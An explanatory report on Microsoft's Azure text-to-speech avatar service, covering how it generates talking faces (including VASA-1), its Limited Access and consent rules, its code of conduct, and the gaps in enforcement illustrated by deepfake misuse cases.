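# Azure text-to-speech avatar: Microsoft's photorealistic talking avatars and the rules for using them

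## What the service does and why Microsoft restricts it

Azure text-to-speech avatar is a service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, that turns written text into video of a photorealistic person speaking. A customer types a script, chooses a face and a voice, and receives a video of someone saying words that nobody was filmed saying. Microsoft released the service on 15 November 2023, during its annual Ignite conference, as a public preview, a trial version that customers could use before Microsoft considered it finished.

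In Microsoft's announcement, *Azure AI Speech announces public preview of text to speech avatar*, Ma (2023) gave two reasons for building the service. Filming takes time and money, and businesses could make training videos and product introductions faster from typed text. Large language models had also improved conversation with software enough that a face might make chatbots and virtual assistants more engaging. Commerzbank, a German bank, was already working on an "AI Banking Avatar". Ma also listed customer testimonials as a possible use, which is odd because a testimonial is only worth something if a customer gave it.

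The release included standard and custom avatars. A standard avatar is a stock figure that Microsoft supplies; in 2023 and 2024 Microsoft called these "prebuilt". A custom avatar belongs to one customer and reproduces a person the customer chooses, whom Microsoft calls the avatar talent. At launch, the customer had to upload video of that person, and the service trained a model on it. Since late 2025, a single image can be enough, so there are now custom video avatars and custom photo avatars.

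A museum that wants a talking guide can use a stock avatar. To give the guide the face of an actor it has hired, the museum needs a custom avatar, which Microsoft offers only to customers whose intended use it has approved.

### From a sentence to a talking face

The original system has three components, and a short line from the museum's script shows what each one does: "This map is old."

First, a text analyser converts the writing into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The line has eleven. The system does not work directly from letters because the same letter can stand for different sounds, as "s" does in "this" and "is".

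Next, an audio synthesiser predicts the line's acoustic features, such as how its pitch and loudness change over time, and produces the voice. Up to this point the process is ordinary text to speech. The voice can be a stock one or a copy of a particular person's.

The avatar model then predicts the video frames that match the acoustic features. The lips have to close for the "m" and the "p" of "map" and round for the start of "old". Microsoft's *Transparency note*, a document on how its speech services work and their limits, uses the term visemes for these key poses of the lips, jaw and tongue. The model has learned from recorded video how a given face looks when making each sound.

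Because the sound drives the picture, an avatar's voice and face can come from different people. According to Microsoft's *What is custom text to speech avatar*, a custom avatar can work in every language that the service's voices cover, so the avatar of an actor who speaks only English could lead the tour in Japanese. The museum could also give the actor's face a stranger's voice. If it copies both from the same person, Ma noted, the avatar will closely resemble that person. The actor's part ends with the recording, and whoever controls the text then decides what the actor appears to say.

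Customers can generate video in two ways. In batch mode, they submit a finished script and collect a video file later. The script can be plain text or use Speech Synthesis Markup Language, a notation that controls pronunciation and can cue gestures such as a wave. Customers also choose a style, such as standing or sitting, and can request a transparent background for laying the avatar over slides or other footage. Ma suggested training films, advertisements and a "CEO digital twin" to present at a conference.

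In real-time mode, the avatar answers people as they talk to it. In Ma's demonstration, the avatar played a saleswoman for an online outdoor equipment shop. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote her replies, searched the product catalogue, looked up customers' accounts and could place an order if the item was in stock.

The museum's staff can check a batch video before visitors see it, but in a live conversation nobody reads the language model's sentences before the avatar speaks them. The avatar would say whatever the model generates with the actor's face, so before taking the job, an actor would want to know which mode the museum plans to use.

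The early results were uneven. A reader, jsayols, commented under Ma's post that the avatar was "somehow scary" because it kept moving when it should have been still and the sound lagged behind the lips.

### The deepfake problem

A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. The museum's guide fits that definition, even though the actor gave permission for it.

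Ma wrote that Microsoft had designed the service to protect people's rights, keep dealings between humans and computers transparent, and counteract "the proliferation of harmful deepfakes and misleading content". Ma gave this as the reason for making custom avatars a Limited Access feature, available only to customers who register and only for certain uses.

Before it released the avatar, Microsoft had already restricted custom neural voice, its feature for synthesising a particular person's voice, over the same worry. Speech Technology's *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities* reported that Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, saw promise in the technology for education and accessibility but found it easy to imagine someone using it "to inappropriately impersonate speakers and deceive listeners". An avatar adds a matching face, which makes the impersonation more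 convincing.

The technology news site TechCrunch called the new product a "deepfakes creator". futurework.blog's *Photorealistic talking avatars with Azure AI Speech* (2023) rejects that label, arguing that deepfakes are "often/always malicious", whereas these avatars are for business and follow Microsoft's guidelines on responsible AI. This defence makes malice part of the definition of a deepfake, but malice depends on the customer's intent, and the software renders honest and fraudulent scripts in the same way.

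At launch, Microsoft said it restricted custom avatars to counter deepfakes. That makes sense only if a custom avatar could become a deepfake, so the company had in effect accepted its critics' premise and was relying on choosing its customers well. Whether that is enough depends on how carefully Microsoft reviews applications and on what it can see after it approves one.

Requiring approval for custom avatars guards against the impersonation of a chosen person, but it does much less to prevent "misleading content", the other half of Ma's phrase. A stock avatar can read out false medical advice without impersonating anybody. Microsoft relies mainly on its code of conduct, a binding list of required and forbidden practices, to prevent this.

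### VASA-1

The 2023 pipeline needed video of the person, so the person had to turn up and perform. In April 2024, *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research Asia, showed how to animate just one photograph from a clip of speech, with expressions, shifts of gaze and head movements as well as moving lips.

The method has two stages. The first separates a face into parts using encoders, networks that compress an image into numbers. The encoders extract a three-dimensional description of the face's appearance and separate codes for identity, head pose and "facial dynamics", which covers lips, expression, gaze and blinking together. A decoder turns these back into a picture.

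To avoid mixing information between the codes, the researchers used swaps between two frames of the same person from one video. They put the first frame's head pose on the second frame and the second frame's facial dynamics on the first. Both pictures should then show the same pose and expression, so they trained the networks to reduce any difference between them. A further penalty discouraged changes of identity when the networks transferred one person's movements to another person.

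The second stage produces movement from sound, using a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise. Call a real sequence of pose and dynamics codes X⁰. The researchers added random noise to it, giving Xᵗ at noise level t, and trained a network H to recover the original. The network also receives a set of conditions C, chiefly the accompanying audio. Training minimises the average of

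‖X⁰ − H(Xᵗ, t, C)‖²

which is the squared distance between the true movement and the network's guess. To animate a new face, the system starts from noise, cleans it up in 50 steps under the guidance of the speech, and passes the resulting movements to the decoder together with the appearance and identity from the photograph. Further conditions let the user set the direction of gaze and the distance from the camera, or nudge the emotion.

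Because of this division of labour, one photograph is enough. The network learned how people move when they talk from about 500,000 short clips of roughly 9,500 speakers, so it can animate a new face without learning how that particular actor moves.

VASA-1 produces video at 512 by 512 pixels. On a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it reached 45 frames per second when processing in bulk and up to 40 when streaming, with a delay of 170 milliseconds before the first frame. That is fast enough for conversation, and anyone with a copy of the model could run it at home without oversight.

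Xu and colleagues tested VASA-1 on 32 one-minute recordings, mostly of coaching sessions and lectures. On an automatic score for how well lips match sound, VASA-1 got 7.96 and the real footage 7.19. The researchers attribute this to a setting that strengthens the influence of the audio, so the higher score does not show that the generated video was more lifelike than the real footage. On a measure of how far generated clips differ from real ones, where lower is better, VASA-1 scored 105.9, compared with 209.8 for the best of three earlier methods and 29.3 for real video.

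The team also trained a detector that told VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. But they built it for this one generator, and a laboratory result is weak evidence of how well it would work on clips that social media sites have compressed a few times.

Microsoft declined to release the model. In a statement that The Stack dates to 15 April, the researchers acknowledged that people could misuse the technique to impersonate others. They said they would not release a demo, API, product or further implementation details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with proper regulations, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*. heise online's *VASA* gave the same account.

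Biometric Update relayed one criticism, which compared Microsoft to someone who invents dynamite and then remarks that it could be misused to blow things up. Kevin Surace, chair of the authentication company Token, thought the refusal was temporary, saying that Microsoft and others had "held back for now" while they worked out privacy and usage. He also doubted that regulation could ever work, because so much of the field is open source.

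Surace was right about the first point. Nineteen months later, at Ignite 2025, Microsoft added VASA-1 to the avatar service. *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry* (DONGLI, 2025) announced a public preview of photo avatars "powered by Microsoft Research's VASA-1 model". These avatars show only the head. Microsoft supplied 30 standard ones, and customers could have a custom one made from a single image, without the long video shoot and model training that a video avatar requires. Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, used photo avatars as assistants in training sessions for pilots, cabin crew and engineers. The service's entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Azure-Speech-Text-to-speech-Avatar*, now lists VASA-1 as part of the system.

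Microsoft did not explain the change. Its November announcement launched a product and a programming interface, two of the things its April 2024 statement had ruled out, but did not mention that statement or explain why the company was now certain. Microsoft could argue that it was supervising use of the technology and had kept control of it, since the model stays on its servers and it already had an approval process for custom avatars. That would be a reasonable argument, but Microsoft did not make it, and an approval process does not make responsible use certain.

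Photo avatars depend much more than video avatars on Microsoft's check that the person pictured has consented. A video avatar requires several minutes of purpose-made footage, which is hard to get from someone who has not agreed to be filmed, while a photograph of almost anyone can be found online.

### From preview to self-service

Video avatars left preview in the second half of 2024. Microsoft's *Boost your AI with Azure's new Phi model* announced general availability, meaning Microsoft supports the product for ordinary commercial use, and mentioned invisible watermarks in the output. It also told developers to apply for access even if they wanted only prebuilt avatars. Ma's launch post had described that step for custom avatars. The video was 1920 by 1080 pixels at 25 frames per second, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces general availability of Text to Speech Avatar*.

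At that time Microsoft's engineers still helped build every custom avatar. In November 2024, *Latest updates to the Azure AI Speech Service* (HeikoRa, 2024) promised that customers would soon be able to build their own, and announced a cut in the price of live conversation with a custom avatar from $1 to $0.60 a minute, or $36 an hour. The self-service portal opened in preview on 14 January 2025. *Create a custom text to speech avatar through self-service* (Liao, 2025) explained that an approved customer uploads a few minutes of video and a recording of the performer's consent, then trains the model without Microsoft's engineers. In September 2025, *Latest Avatar Updates* (Zhao, 2025) announced custom avatars in 4K resolution for larger displays, which would suit a museum that wants a life-size guide.

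Photo avatars followed the same path, but faster. They entered preview in November 2025, and Microsoft still listed them as a preview in February 2026. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) announced that customers could create custom photo avatars themselves as a finished feature. Until then, customers had to go through a manual process with Microsoft's teams, which limited custom photo avatars to a small number of partners. Microsoft described that process as a bottleneck, and it was, but it also meant that Microsoft's employees handled each case themselves. Microsoft promised that the work would now take hours instead of weeks.

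Later in 2026, Microsoft introduced VASA-2 Photo Avatar in a post on its *azure speech* blog page. The avatar is still made from one photograph, but it shows the upper body as well as the head and gives customers more control over facial expressions. Another post on that page describes AI agents that join Microsoft Teams video meetings as participants, with an avatar on camera. One suggested role is the "digital twin" of a specific person, created with that person's consent, which Microsoft recommends especially for executives who are short of time.

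## Choosing an avatar and getting permission to use it

The museum has to choose a standard avatar, a custom video avatar or a custom photo avatar before it applies for anything. The requirements below come from Microsoft's guide to custom avatars as of February 2026, and the picture sizes come from Microsoft's overview of the service as of June 2026.

| | Standard avatar | Custom video avatar | Custom photo avatar |
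| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer supplies | A script | At least 10 minutes of video of the person | One photograph |
| Viewers see | A stock figure that other customers can also use | The chosen person, half or full body, in up to 4K | The chosen person's head, at 512 by 512 pixels |
| Consent recording | No | Yes | Yes, if the photograph shows a real person |
| Microsoft's approval | No | Yes | Yes |

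Video is the better choice for a life-size guide in the entrance hall, since a head 512 pixels wide would look coarse on a large screen, but it takes more work. Training normally needs 20 to 40 compute hours, according to Microsoft's *How to create a custom video avatar*, and the avatar always wears what the actor wore for the filming. To show the same guide in a toga in the Roman rooms, the museum would have to film the actor again and train a second model.

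The picture for a photo avatar can show someone who does not exist. The museum could submit an image of an invented Victorian curator and skip the consent recording, though it would still need Microsoft's approval. Giving the curator a voice would be harder than with a video avatar, because Microsoft can copy an actor's voice from video footage but a photograph has no sound. The museum would have to use one of Microsoft's custom voice features, which have their own Limited Access rules.

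A standard avatar avoids all of this, but other customers may be using the same face. By July 2025, customers no longer had to apply for standard avatars, according to Microsoft's transparency note.

### Applying for Limited Access

Only managed customers, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible for a custom avatar. When the self-service portal opened, Liao named customers including KPMG, Fujifilm and Coca-Cola, which are the kind of company that has such a team. A small museum probably doesn't have one, and harmless plans would not make it eligible. Microsoft does not explain the restriction. A plausible reason is that it knows who its managed customers are and can reach them if something goes wrong.

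The applicant fills in a registration form, using an email address at its organisation because Microsoft automatically rejects personal ones. It chooses its intended use from a list and accepts the terms of service. If its use is not listed, it cannot apply, but it can suggest an addition through a feedback form. Microsoft says it will reply within five to ten business days, though some reviews take longer.

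As of April 2026, Microsoft emailed successful applicants a confirmation and let them start at once, but only on the use they had registered. A museum with approval for guided tours cannot put the same avatar in a fundraising advertisement unless Microsoft has also approved marketing. Microsoft may ask customers to verify their information again, but it sets no schedule for this. Rejected applicants can address the reasons for the rejection, add detail about their plans and resubmit.

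Microsoft invites companies without an account team to send in the form anyway and promises to contact them about any "opportunities to join an eligibility program". However, it also states on the same page that it cannot currently accept requests to become a managed customer.

In *Custom Avatar*, a question posted on Microsoft's support forum on 11 May, Amrutha M (2026) reported having filled in the form and heard nothing. A moderator replied the same day that the engineering team was probably still reviewing the request and that approval typically took one to two weeks. The moderator linked to the eligibility rules but did not ask whether Amrutha M was a managed customer. On 28 May, a second moderator explained that only managed customers could have the feature and suggested contacting the sales team. The second moderator added that a customer who became managed could ask its Microsoft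 contact to speed up the request.

The thread ends there, so it is unclear whether Microsoft ever formally refused the application. A single case doesn't show how often this happens. But the cause of the delay was already in the published rules, and people with almost no chance of approval can still submit the form and wait.

Microsoft almost certainly still restricted access to custom photo avatars after making them self-service in June 2026. Its notice described a new way for "enterprise customers" to build an avatar and did not mention eligibility, but it linked to the same how-to guide that, in April, said Microsoft limited access by eligibility and use. The overview of June 2026 also still referred to a Limited Access process for custom avatars. When Microsoft made video avatars self-service in January 2025, Liao wrote that customers still had to register and pass a review, and that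 the service was not available to individuals for personal use. As late as August, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) said customers needed Limited Access approval for the related custom voice feature.

### The eight approved uses

A managed customer still has to want the avatar for something Microsoft allows. In its transparency note of July 2025, Microsoft approved eight uses of custom avatars and prohibited all others:

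- virtual assistants and chatbots, including sales assistants and "virtual companions"
- business content, such as marketing, product information and internal communications
- education, including online courses and guided museum tours
- entertainment, such as videos, games and virtual reality
- accessibility, to help people with speech impairments communicate
- self-authored content, in which the avatar reads what the avatar talent has written
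- public service information, such as traffic, weather and announcements in public venues, but not news
- translation of conversations and video

Most of these categories specify the setting in which an avatar is used, but not what it says. An avatar approved for marketing can praise a useless product as well as a good one. The exception is self-authored content, which the talent must write. It would be the safest category for an actor worried about what their avatar could be made to say, but it would not suit the museum, because its curators write the script.

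Customers can use standard avatars for the eight approved purposes and for any other purpose that complies with Microsoft's acceptable use policy and code of conduct.

### What the code of conduct forbids

Until early 2025, avatars came under Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*. On 26 February 2025, Microsoft merged this code with its codes for generative AI and facial recognition to form a single code for all its business AI services. It published version 2.0 on 1 April. Microsoft said the new code differed in "structure and phrasing" and would fit better with new regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

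Version 2.0 prohibits customers from impersonating anyone without "explicit and valid consent" and from deceiving or intentionally misinforming people, for example through false advertising. They may not claim to speak for a person, company or government body without permission. Microsoft also forbids intentionally deceptive content likely to harm the public interest, including on health, safety and elections. Chatbots may not be erotic or romantic, which limits the "virtual companions" in the list of approved uses.

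Microsoft bars customers from simulating the voice or image of politicians or government officials, "even with their consent". It does not give its reasons, but consent protects only the person copied. Voters used to an official synthetic version of their mayor would find it harder to recognise a fake one.

The ban on simulating politicians carried over unchanged from the speech code. The speech code also barred customers from using avatars "to enhance the authority or credibility of content" on financial, health, legal, political or spiritual matters, but Version 2.0, which was still in force in July 2025, has no such rule. Microsoft can update the code at any time, so a later version may have restored it.

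This rule was not redundant, because it applied to true statements as well as false ones, although Microsoft summarised the changes in the February merger as consolidation and the removal of redundancies. Suppose a clinic has a standard avatar play a reassuring doctor and read out accurate vaccine advice. Under the old wording, this was at least doubtful, because the avatar was there to make the advice more credible. Version 2.0 allows this if the clinic tells viewers that the doctor is synthetic and does not otherwise mislead them.

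There is a case for dropping the rule. Commerzbank's banking avatar, which Ma presented as a model customer at launch, was hard to reconcile with a ban on lending credibility to financial content. Taken literally, the ban would have ruled out many ordinary, useful videos. Some of its purpose survives in the transparency note, where Microsoft warns that highly realistic synthetic voices may not suit financial transactions or situations that call for empathy, but this is advice that customers can ignore without breaking a rule.

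Several smaller protections also disappeared or became weaker. The speech code prohibited using avatars to disguise policy positions or political ideologies, spread unattributed content, or misrepresent sources. Version 2.0 has no equally specific bans, although its rules on deception cover some of the same uses. The speech code banned unsolicited calls and bulk messages outright, whereas version 2.0 mentions them only as a means of deceiving or harmfully manipulating people. Microsoft had also promised to email recent users whenever it changed the speech code, but under the unified code customers have to keep track of changes themselves.

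In other respects the unified code is stricter. Customers must now put "strong technical controls" on the inputs and outputs of their applications, test them continuously and keep people in charge of consequential decisions. A museum that uses an actor's avatar as a live guide, for example, has to take precautions against visitors getting it to say something obscene.

### Five proposals

The museum guide is the easiest case. Microsoft lists guided museum tours among the approved educational uses for "a fictional brand or character avatar", which fits an actor playing a guide. If the museum hired a famous actor and the avatar introduced itself by the actor's own name, it would no longer be an obviously fictional character, and the museum would do better to ask Microsoft before filming.

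A company may also use an avatar of its chief executive, since the business content category lists "digital twins of a business leader to promote a brand" as an example. The executive has to consent, and the rules on deception apply to the script, so the avatar may not announce invented profits. If the executive became a government minister, the company would have to stop using the avatar because of the ban on simulating officials.

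Microsoft generally does not allow a news presenter modelled on a real person, because it excludes "journalistic or news content" from public service information and prohibits any use not on its list of permitted uses. A reporter who wanted a double to read her own articles could try to register it as self-authored content, a category with no exclusion for news. The wording does not make clear whether this is allowed, and Microsoft might well refuse. Neither the transparency note nor version 2.0 of the code bars a standard avatar from reading honest news to viewers who know that it is synthetic.

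A city could not create an avatar of its mayor, even with the mayor's consent, because the rules ban simulating politicians. The ban applies whatever the purpose, so a mayor who had lost the ability to speak could not have an avatar, even though accessibility is an approved use. The city could still use a standard avatar to announce road closures, or apply for an avatar modelled on an actor.

The ban on false advertising rules out the invented customer testimonial. This case is more awkward for Microsoft, because Ma suggested customer testimonials in the post launching the service and did not distinguish real ones from invented ones. A company could follow that suggestion honestly if a real customer wrote a review and agreed to have a double deliver it. A standard avatar could read the same review if the company made clear that the figure on screen was not the customer. But if nobody bought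 the boots, a video of a smiling woman praising them is false advertising. Labeling the video as AI-made does not help, because viewers who know the woman is synthetic may still believe that a customer said those words.

### How Microsoft enforces the rules

The fake testimonial breaks the code, but a company using a standard avatar could probably produce it without anyone at Microsoft noticing. The first check is an automatic filter, which was still in preview in April 2026. It screens the script as the service turns it into speech, according to Microsoft's page on data and privacy. The filter comes from Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft describes as flagging hate speech and sexual, violent and self-harm content. Deception is not among those categories and would be hard to add, because whether a sentence like "I have worn these boots for ten years" is a lie depends on facts that are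 not in the script.

Microsoft also does not build up a record that it could search later. It does not keep the text or video from real-time sessions. It stores batch scripts and finished videos for customers to collect, and customers can delete both at any time. This is good for privacy, since an archive of everything customers' avatars had said would itself be a hazard, but it leaves investigators with less evidence.

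Microsoft therefore depends heavily on other people to report abuse. Anyone can report a suspected violation through an online portal, which asks for evidence and, if possible, service information from the call to Microsoft's software. The customer's developers would have that information, but someone who sees a suspicious clip on social media would have only the clip. Customers must also give their own users a way to report problems, though this relies on the customer being honest.

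The main penalty is loss of access. In the speech code, Microsoft wrote that customers who violated the terms of service "will lose access". In version 2.0, it changed this to "may lose access", at its sole discretion. Microsoft can now respond proportionately to a careless mistake, or not respond to a violation at all. The threat of losing a service could be serious for a managed customer that runs much of its business on Azure, but somebody who opened an account last week to make one video with a standard avatar has little to lose.

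### Misuse of stock avatars

The best-documented example of this weakness comes from Synthesia, a British company that sells a similar service. In late 2022 Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found two videos from "Wolf News", an apparently fictitious broadcaster, among the output of Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese propaganda network. It described them in its 2023 report *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. In one, a news anchor accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" about gun violence. The other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate.

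Graphika's analysts first took the anchors for paid actors. They then ran reverse image searches and found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos. In one video, the man introduced himself as an avatar. Both were stock avatars on the website of Synthesia, which called them Anna and Jason and sold subscriptions starting at $30 a month.

Synthesia had rules against this. It said it did not tolerate political content and that it screened everything before release. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reported that four people at the company watched for violations and that they found propaganda harder to flag than hate speech or explicit material. Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, took responsibility for the lapse, and the company banned the subscribers.

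The videos did little harm. Their scripts were full of grammatical errors, which language models have since made easy to fix, and none that Graphika identified had more than 300 views. Graphika thought the propagandists used the tools mainly because they were fast and cheap. Within weeks, it saw unidentified people use the same tools to make videos aimed at audiences in Burkina Faso.

Azure's approval process would not have stopped Wolf News, because its makers used stock faces and would not have had to apply. The ban on news would not have applied either, since it covers only custom avatars. A text filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm might well have passed a stilted complaint about American politics. Microsoft's code forbids fake accounts and deceptive activity of this kind, so Microsoft could have closed the account once someone reported the videos. The old speech code would have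 made the case simpler, because using an anchor to lend credibility to political content was a violation in itself.

General coverage of Azure's avatars mentions no comparable incident, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Graphika was already tracking the network that spread the Wolf News videos, and could trace the videos only because the same faces appeared elsewhere. A fake testimonial for a small online shop would not attract that kind of attention.

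Approval does not fully control what customers do with custom avatars either. Microsoft approves a category of use before the customer has written most of the script, so a company with permission for marketing can later have its avatar make false claims. But Microsoft knows that customer, has approved a stated purpose and can withdraw a valuable permission. With a standard avatar, it may have only the customer's account and payment method.

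Microsoft restricts its stock avatars less than custom ones, whereas Synthesia now restricts its stock avatars more, to protect the actors whose faces they use.

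## Obtaining consent and building a custom avatar

Once Microsoft has approved its application, the museum needs an agreement with the actor. Microsoft requires every customer to get the avatar talent's explicit written permission and to make sure the agreement "contemplates the duration, use, and any content limitations". This requirement is easy to meet. Even a contract that let the museum use the avatar forever, on any tour and with any script, would probably satisfy it, because it addresses all three.

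The museum must also give the actor, or the actor's agent, Microsoft's *Disclosure for voice and avatar talent*, a document on how synthetic voices and avatars work. Microsoft requires this because some performers may not know how people could misuse the technology. It says customers should educate performers, but it requires only that they share the document.

Microsoft gives advice on pay and control but sets no requirements. It says talent "should have control over their avatar model", including how and where the customer uses it, and should "be compensated for its use". It suggests no rates and does not say whether a single fee for the day's filming is enough. When the service launched in 2023, TechCrunch raised the question of performers' pay for a related voice-cloning feature rather than for avatars.

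Microsoft also recommends that when an avatar is modeled on a well-known person, customers let that person edit or approve what it will say. Limiting this to well-known people is odd. Microsoft is probably concerned that viewers may trust a familiar face too readily, but a famous actor can usually negotiate script approval anyway, and an unknown one often can't.

Liao advises customers to check during casting that the actor is willing to sign a contract offering their likeness, and their voice too if the customer wants to copy it. Casting is also the actor's best chance to ask for limits, such as a three-year term, script approval, or use only in recorded tours.

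### The consent statement

The actor then reads a short script from Microsoft on camera, and the museum uploads the video. The script for Microsoft's custom voice feature gives an idea of the wording. In English, speakers give their full name, name the company, and say they are aware that it will use recordings of their voice "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". Microsoft's *How to create a custom text to speech avatar* describes the avatar statement similarly, as acknowledging the use of the person's image and voice.

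The recording is good evidence that the actor knew about the plan, but this falls short of showing that they agreed to it, and the voice script does not mention pay, time limits or permitted uses. The actor's permission therefore has to come from the written contract.

If the museum also wants the actor's voice, it can use an option called "voice sync for avatar", which trains a synthetic voice on the sound from the same footage. The actor must then read a consent statement that covers both the avatar and the voice, instead of only the avatar. The synced voice works only with that avatar, so the museum could not use it for its telephone line. A "professional voice", which Microsoft trains on more data, can work without the avatar, but the museum would have to apply and pay for it separately. An actor should find out which voice the museum wants.

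The consent statement must be in the same language as the training footage, and Microsoft supplies it in several languages. An actor who performs in English reads it in English, even if the museum plans for the avatar to speak Japanese. An actor who cares about translations can address them in the contract. The museum types in the actor's name and its own, and both must match the names in the recording.

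### Checking the person in the video

Before training, Microsoft checks that the actor's words match its script and that the person reading the consent statement is the person in the training footage. Its descriptions of the second check differ. In its guide to creating an avatar, Microsoft says it "compares" the face in the consent video with randomly chosen training videos, and it still used that wording in April 2026. On its data and privacy page from the same month, Microsoft said it "may compare the face and the voice". Later in the same passage, it said it starts training only when both sets of video "pass actor verification testing".

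If training starts only after the check is passed, Microsoft must make some comparison every time it trains a new avatar. In that case, Microsoft probably uses "may" to reserve legal permission to process faces and voices, not to make the whole check optional. It is less clear that Microsoft always compares voices, because the guide mentions only the face. Microsoft also uses "may" for the comparison before a customer retrains an existing avatar.

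Microsoft explains voice matching in more detail for its custom voice feature. Software turns each recording into a voice signature, a list of numbers representing the characteristics of the speaker's voice, and Microsoft checks whether the signatures match "with reasonable confidence". It gives no error rate for voice matching or for the face check.

The comparison should catch a customer who uses footage of someone other than the person who read the statement. If the museum filmed its hired actor reading the statement but uploaded old interviews with a film star as training data, the faces would not match.

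The consent check cannot detect pressure. If a museum's director asks a receptionist to become the avatar guide and she is afraid to refuse, she can still read the statement as clearly as a volunteer would. So can someone who has not understood that the avatar could answer visitors live, with no one checking its words. The check also does not account for later regret, since the actor consents once and the avatar may stay in use for years.

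Microsoft also doesn't describe any test of whether the consent video is genuine. Systems like VASA-1 can turn a photograph into a video of the person saying any sentence, so a forger could try to fake the actor's consent. Managed customers have a lot to lose from such a forgery, but a dishonest employee at one might still try it.

### Photographs and invented people

Forged consent is a bigger worry with photo avatars because they need only one picture. In May 2026, the moderator who answered Amrutha M still said the process included consent material and manual setup. In its notice announcing the self-service process a month later, Microsoft did not mention consent or explain how it would check a photograph against the consent video.

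Microsoft requires no consent video for a picture of an invented person, so a customer could avoid the requirement by passing off a real photograph as a generated one. An image generator could also produce a face that closely resembles a living person. Microsoft does not explain in its overview how it distinguishes real faces from invented ones.

Microsoft's requirement of a consent video for every real person, taken literally, also rules out photo avatars of the dead, even if their descendants agree. This is a problem for museums in particular. A museum that wanted to animate a photograph of its founder, who died in 1901, would need a video of the founder reading the consent statement. A painted portrait is harder to classify, since it is not a photograph but still shows a real person. The museum would have to ask Microsoft about either one, or hire an actor to play the founder.

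### People whose recordings trained the base models

All of these checks concern the person whose avatar the customer is making. In May 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois sued Microsoft on behalf of a different group, the people whose recordings it allegedly used to build its general voice models. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Microsoft extracted the plaintiffs' voiceprints without telling or asking them. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint.

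The lawyers cite Microsoft's safeguards, including Limited Access, recorded statements and speaker verification, as evidence that it knew voice products need speakers' consent. They argue that it still built "none of them for the upstream voices", meaning the recordings used to build the base models.

These are allegations. The plaintiffs claim "on information and belief" that Microsoft's products draw on each of their voices, which means they believe this but do not know it first-hand. The case is about voices, not faces, but it shows a real limit of the consent process. Microsoft promises not to use a customer's training footage to improve its own models, which protects the museum's actor, but that promise does not cover recordings Microsoft got elsewhere. The plaintiffs want the court to order Microsoft to destroy the voice models or retrain them without the disputed data, which could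 disrupt avatars that use those voices.

### Recording the actor

The clips that the actor has to record depend on how the museum will use the avatar. These are the requirements in Microsoft's *Record video samples for custom text to speech avatar*, as of April 2026:

| Clip | Length | Needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent statement | As long as it takes to read | Every video avatar |
| Natural speaking | More than 10 minutes in total, including 5 without a break | Every video avatar |
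| Silent | 1 minute | Live conversation |
| Speaking in a resting pose | 3 to 5 minutes | Inserting gestures into batch videos |
| Gestures | Up to 10 clips of no more than 10 seconds each | Inserting gestures into batch videos |

Microsoft calls the resting pose "Status 0", a position the actor can hold comfortably while speaking, for example with arms hanging at the sides. Every gesture has to start and end in this pose, or the software cannot insert it smoothly. The silent clip shows the actor smiling and waiting, as if listening to a visitor. To make live avatars move more naturally, Microsoft is also testing an optional clip of one to five minutes in which the actor alternates between listening and speaking. Only invited customers can use this option.

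The actor can talk about anything and does not have to get every word right. After a mistake, they return to the resting pose, wait three seconds and carry on. The camera must record at least 1920 by 1080 pixels at 25 frames per second, or 3840 by 2160 pixels for a 4K avatar, and should stay still during the shoot. A green screen lets the museum place the guide in different rooms later.

Microsoft advises against loose, heavy or complex clothing, so the toga for the Roman rooms would be a poor choice, as would shiny armour. It also advises the actor to look professional if the avatar will report the news, although news reporting is not among the approved uses of custom avatars.

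The 2026 rules call for more than ten minutes of natural speaking, and five minutes is now only the length of the unbroken clip. Older instructions set a lower minimum. Microsoft's *How to record video samples for custom text to speech avatar (preview)*, from 2024, asked for at least five minutes of natural speaking, three to five in the resting pose and one of silence, or roughly ten in total. In January 2025, Liao also gave five minutes as the minimum for natural speaking, but required the resting-pose clip only for gestures, which brought the minimum total down to about six minutes. By July, Microsoft was asking for at least ten minutes of video. This differs from Liao's five-minute figure partly because that figure counted only natural speaking.

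The museum could sensibly record 15 minutes of natural speaking, one minute of silence, five minutes in the resting pose and ten gestures of ten seconds each. That makes 22 minutes and 40 seconds of usable footage, plus the consent statement, and covers both recorded tours and live conversation.

### What the museum pays for

After the upload, Microsoft's software checks the files' format, size and total length, and the museum can then start training the avatar. Microsoft bills training by the compute hour, a measure of machine running time, and charges for at most 96 compute hours.

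The museum also pays to host the trained model for as long as it is deployed, even if no one uses it. Microsoft charges for batch videos by the length of the finished video, and for a live avatar by the time it is active, including when it is silent.

These rules make a recorded tour far cheaper to run than a live guide. Suppose the tour has 20 stops with a 90-second video at each, in English and Japanese, and the live guide is available in the entrance hall eight hours a day, 26 days a month.

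| | Recorded tour | Live guide, per 30-day month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, paid once for both | 20 to 40 compute hours | None extra |
| Hosting | 24 hours | 720 hours |
| Avatar video | 60 minutes in total | 12,480 minutes |

The museum needs only a day of hosting if it has its scripts ready before it deploys the avatar, then generates all the videos and deletes the deployment. To correct a script later, it would have to deploy the avatar again and pay for another 90 seconds of video.

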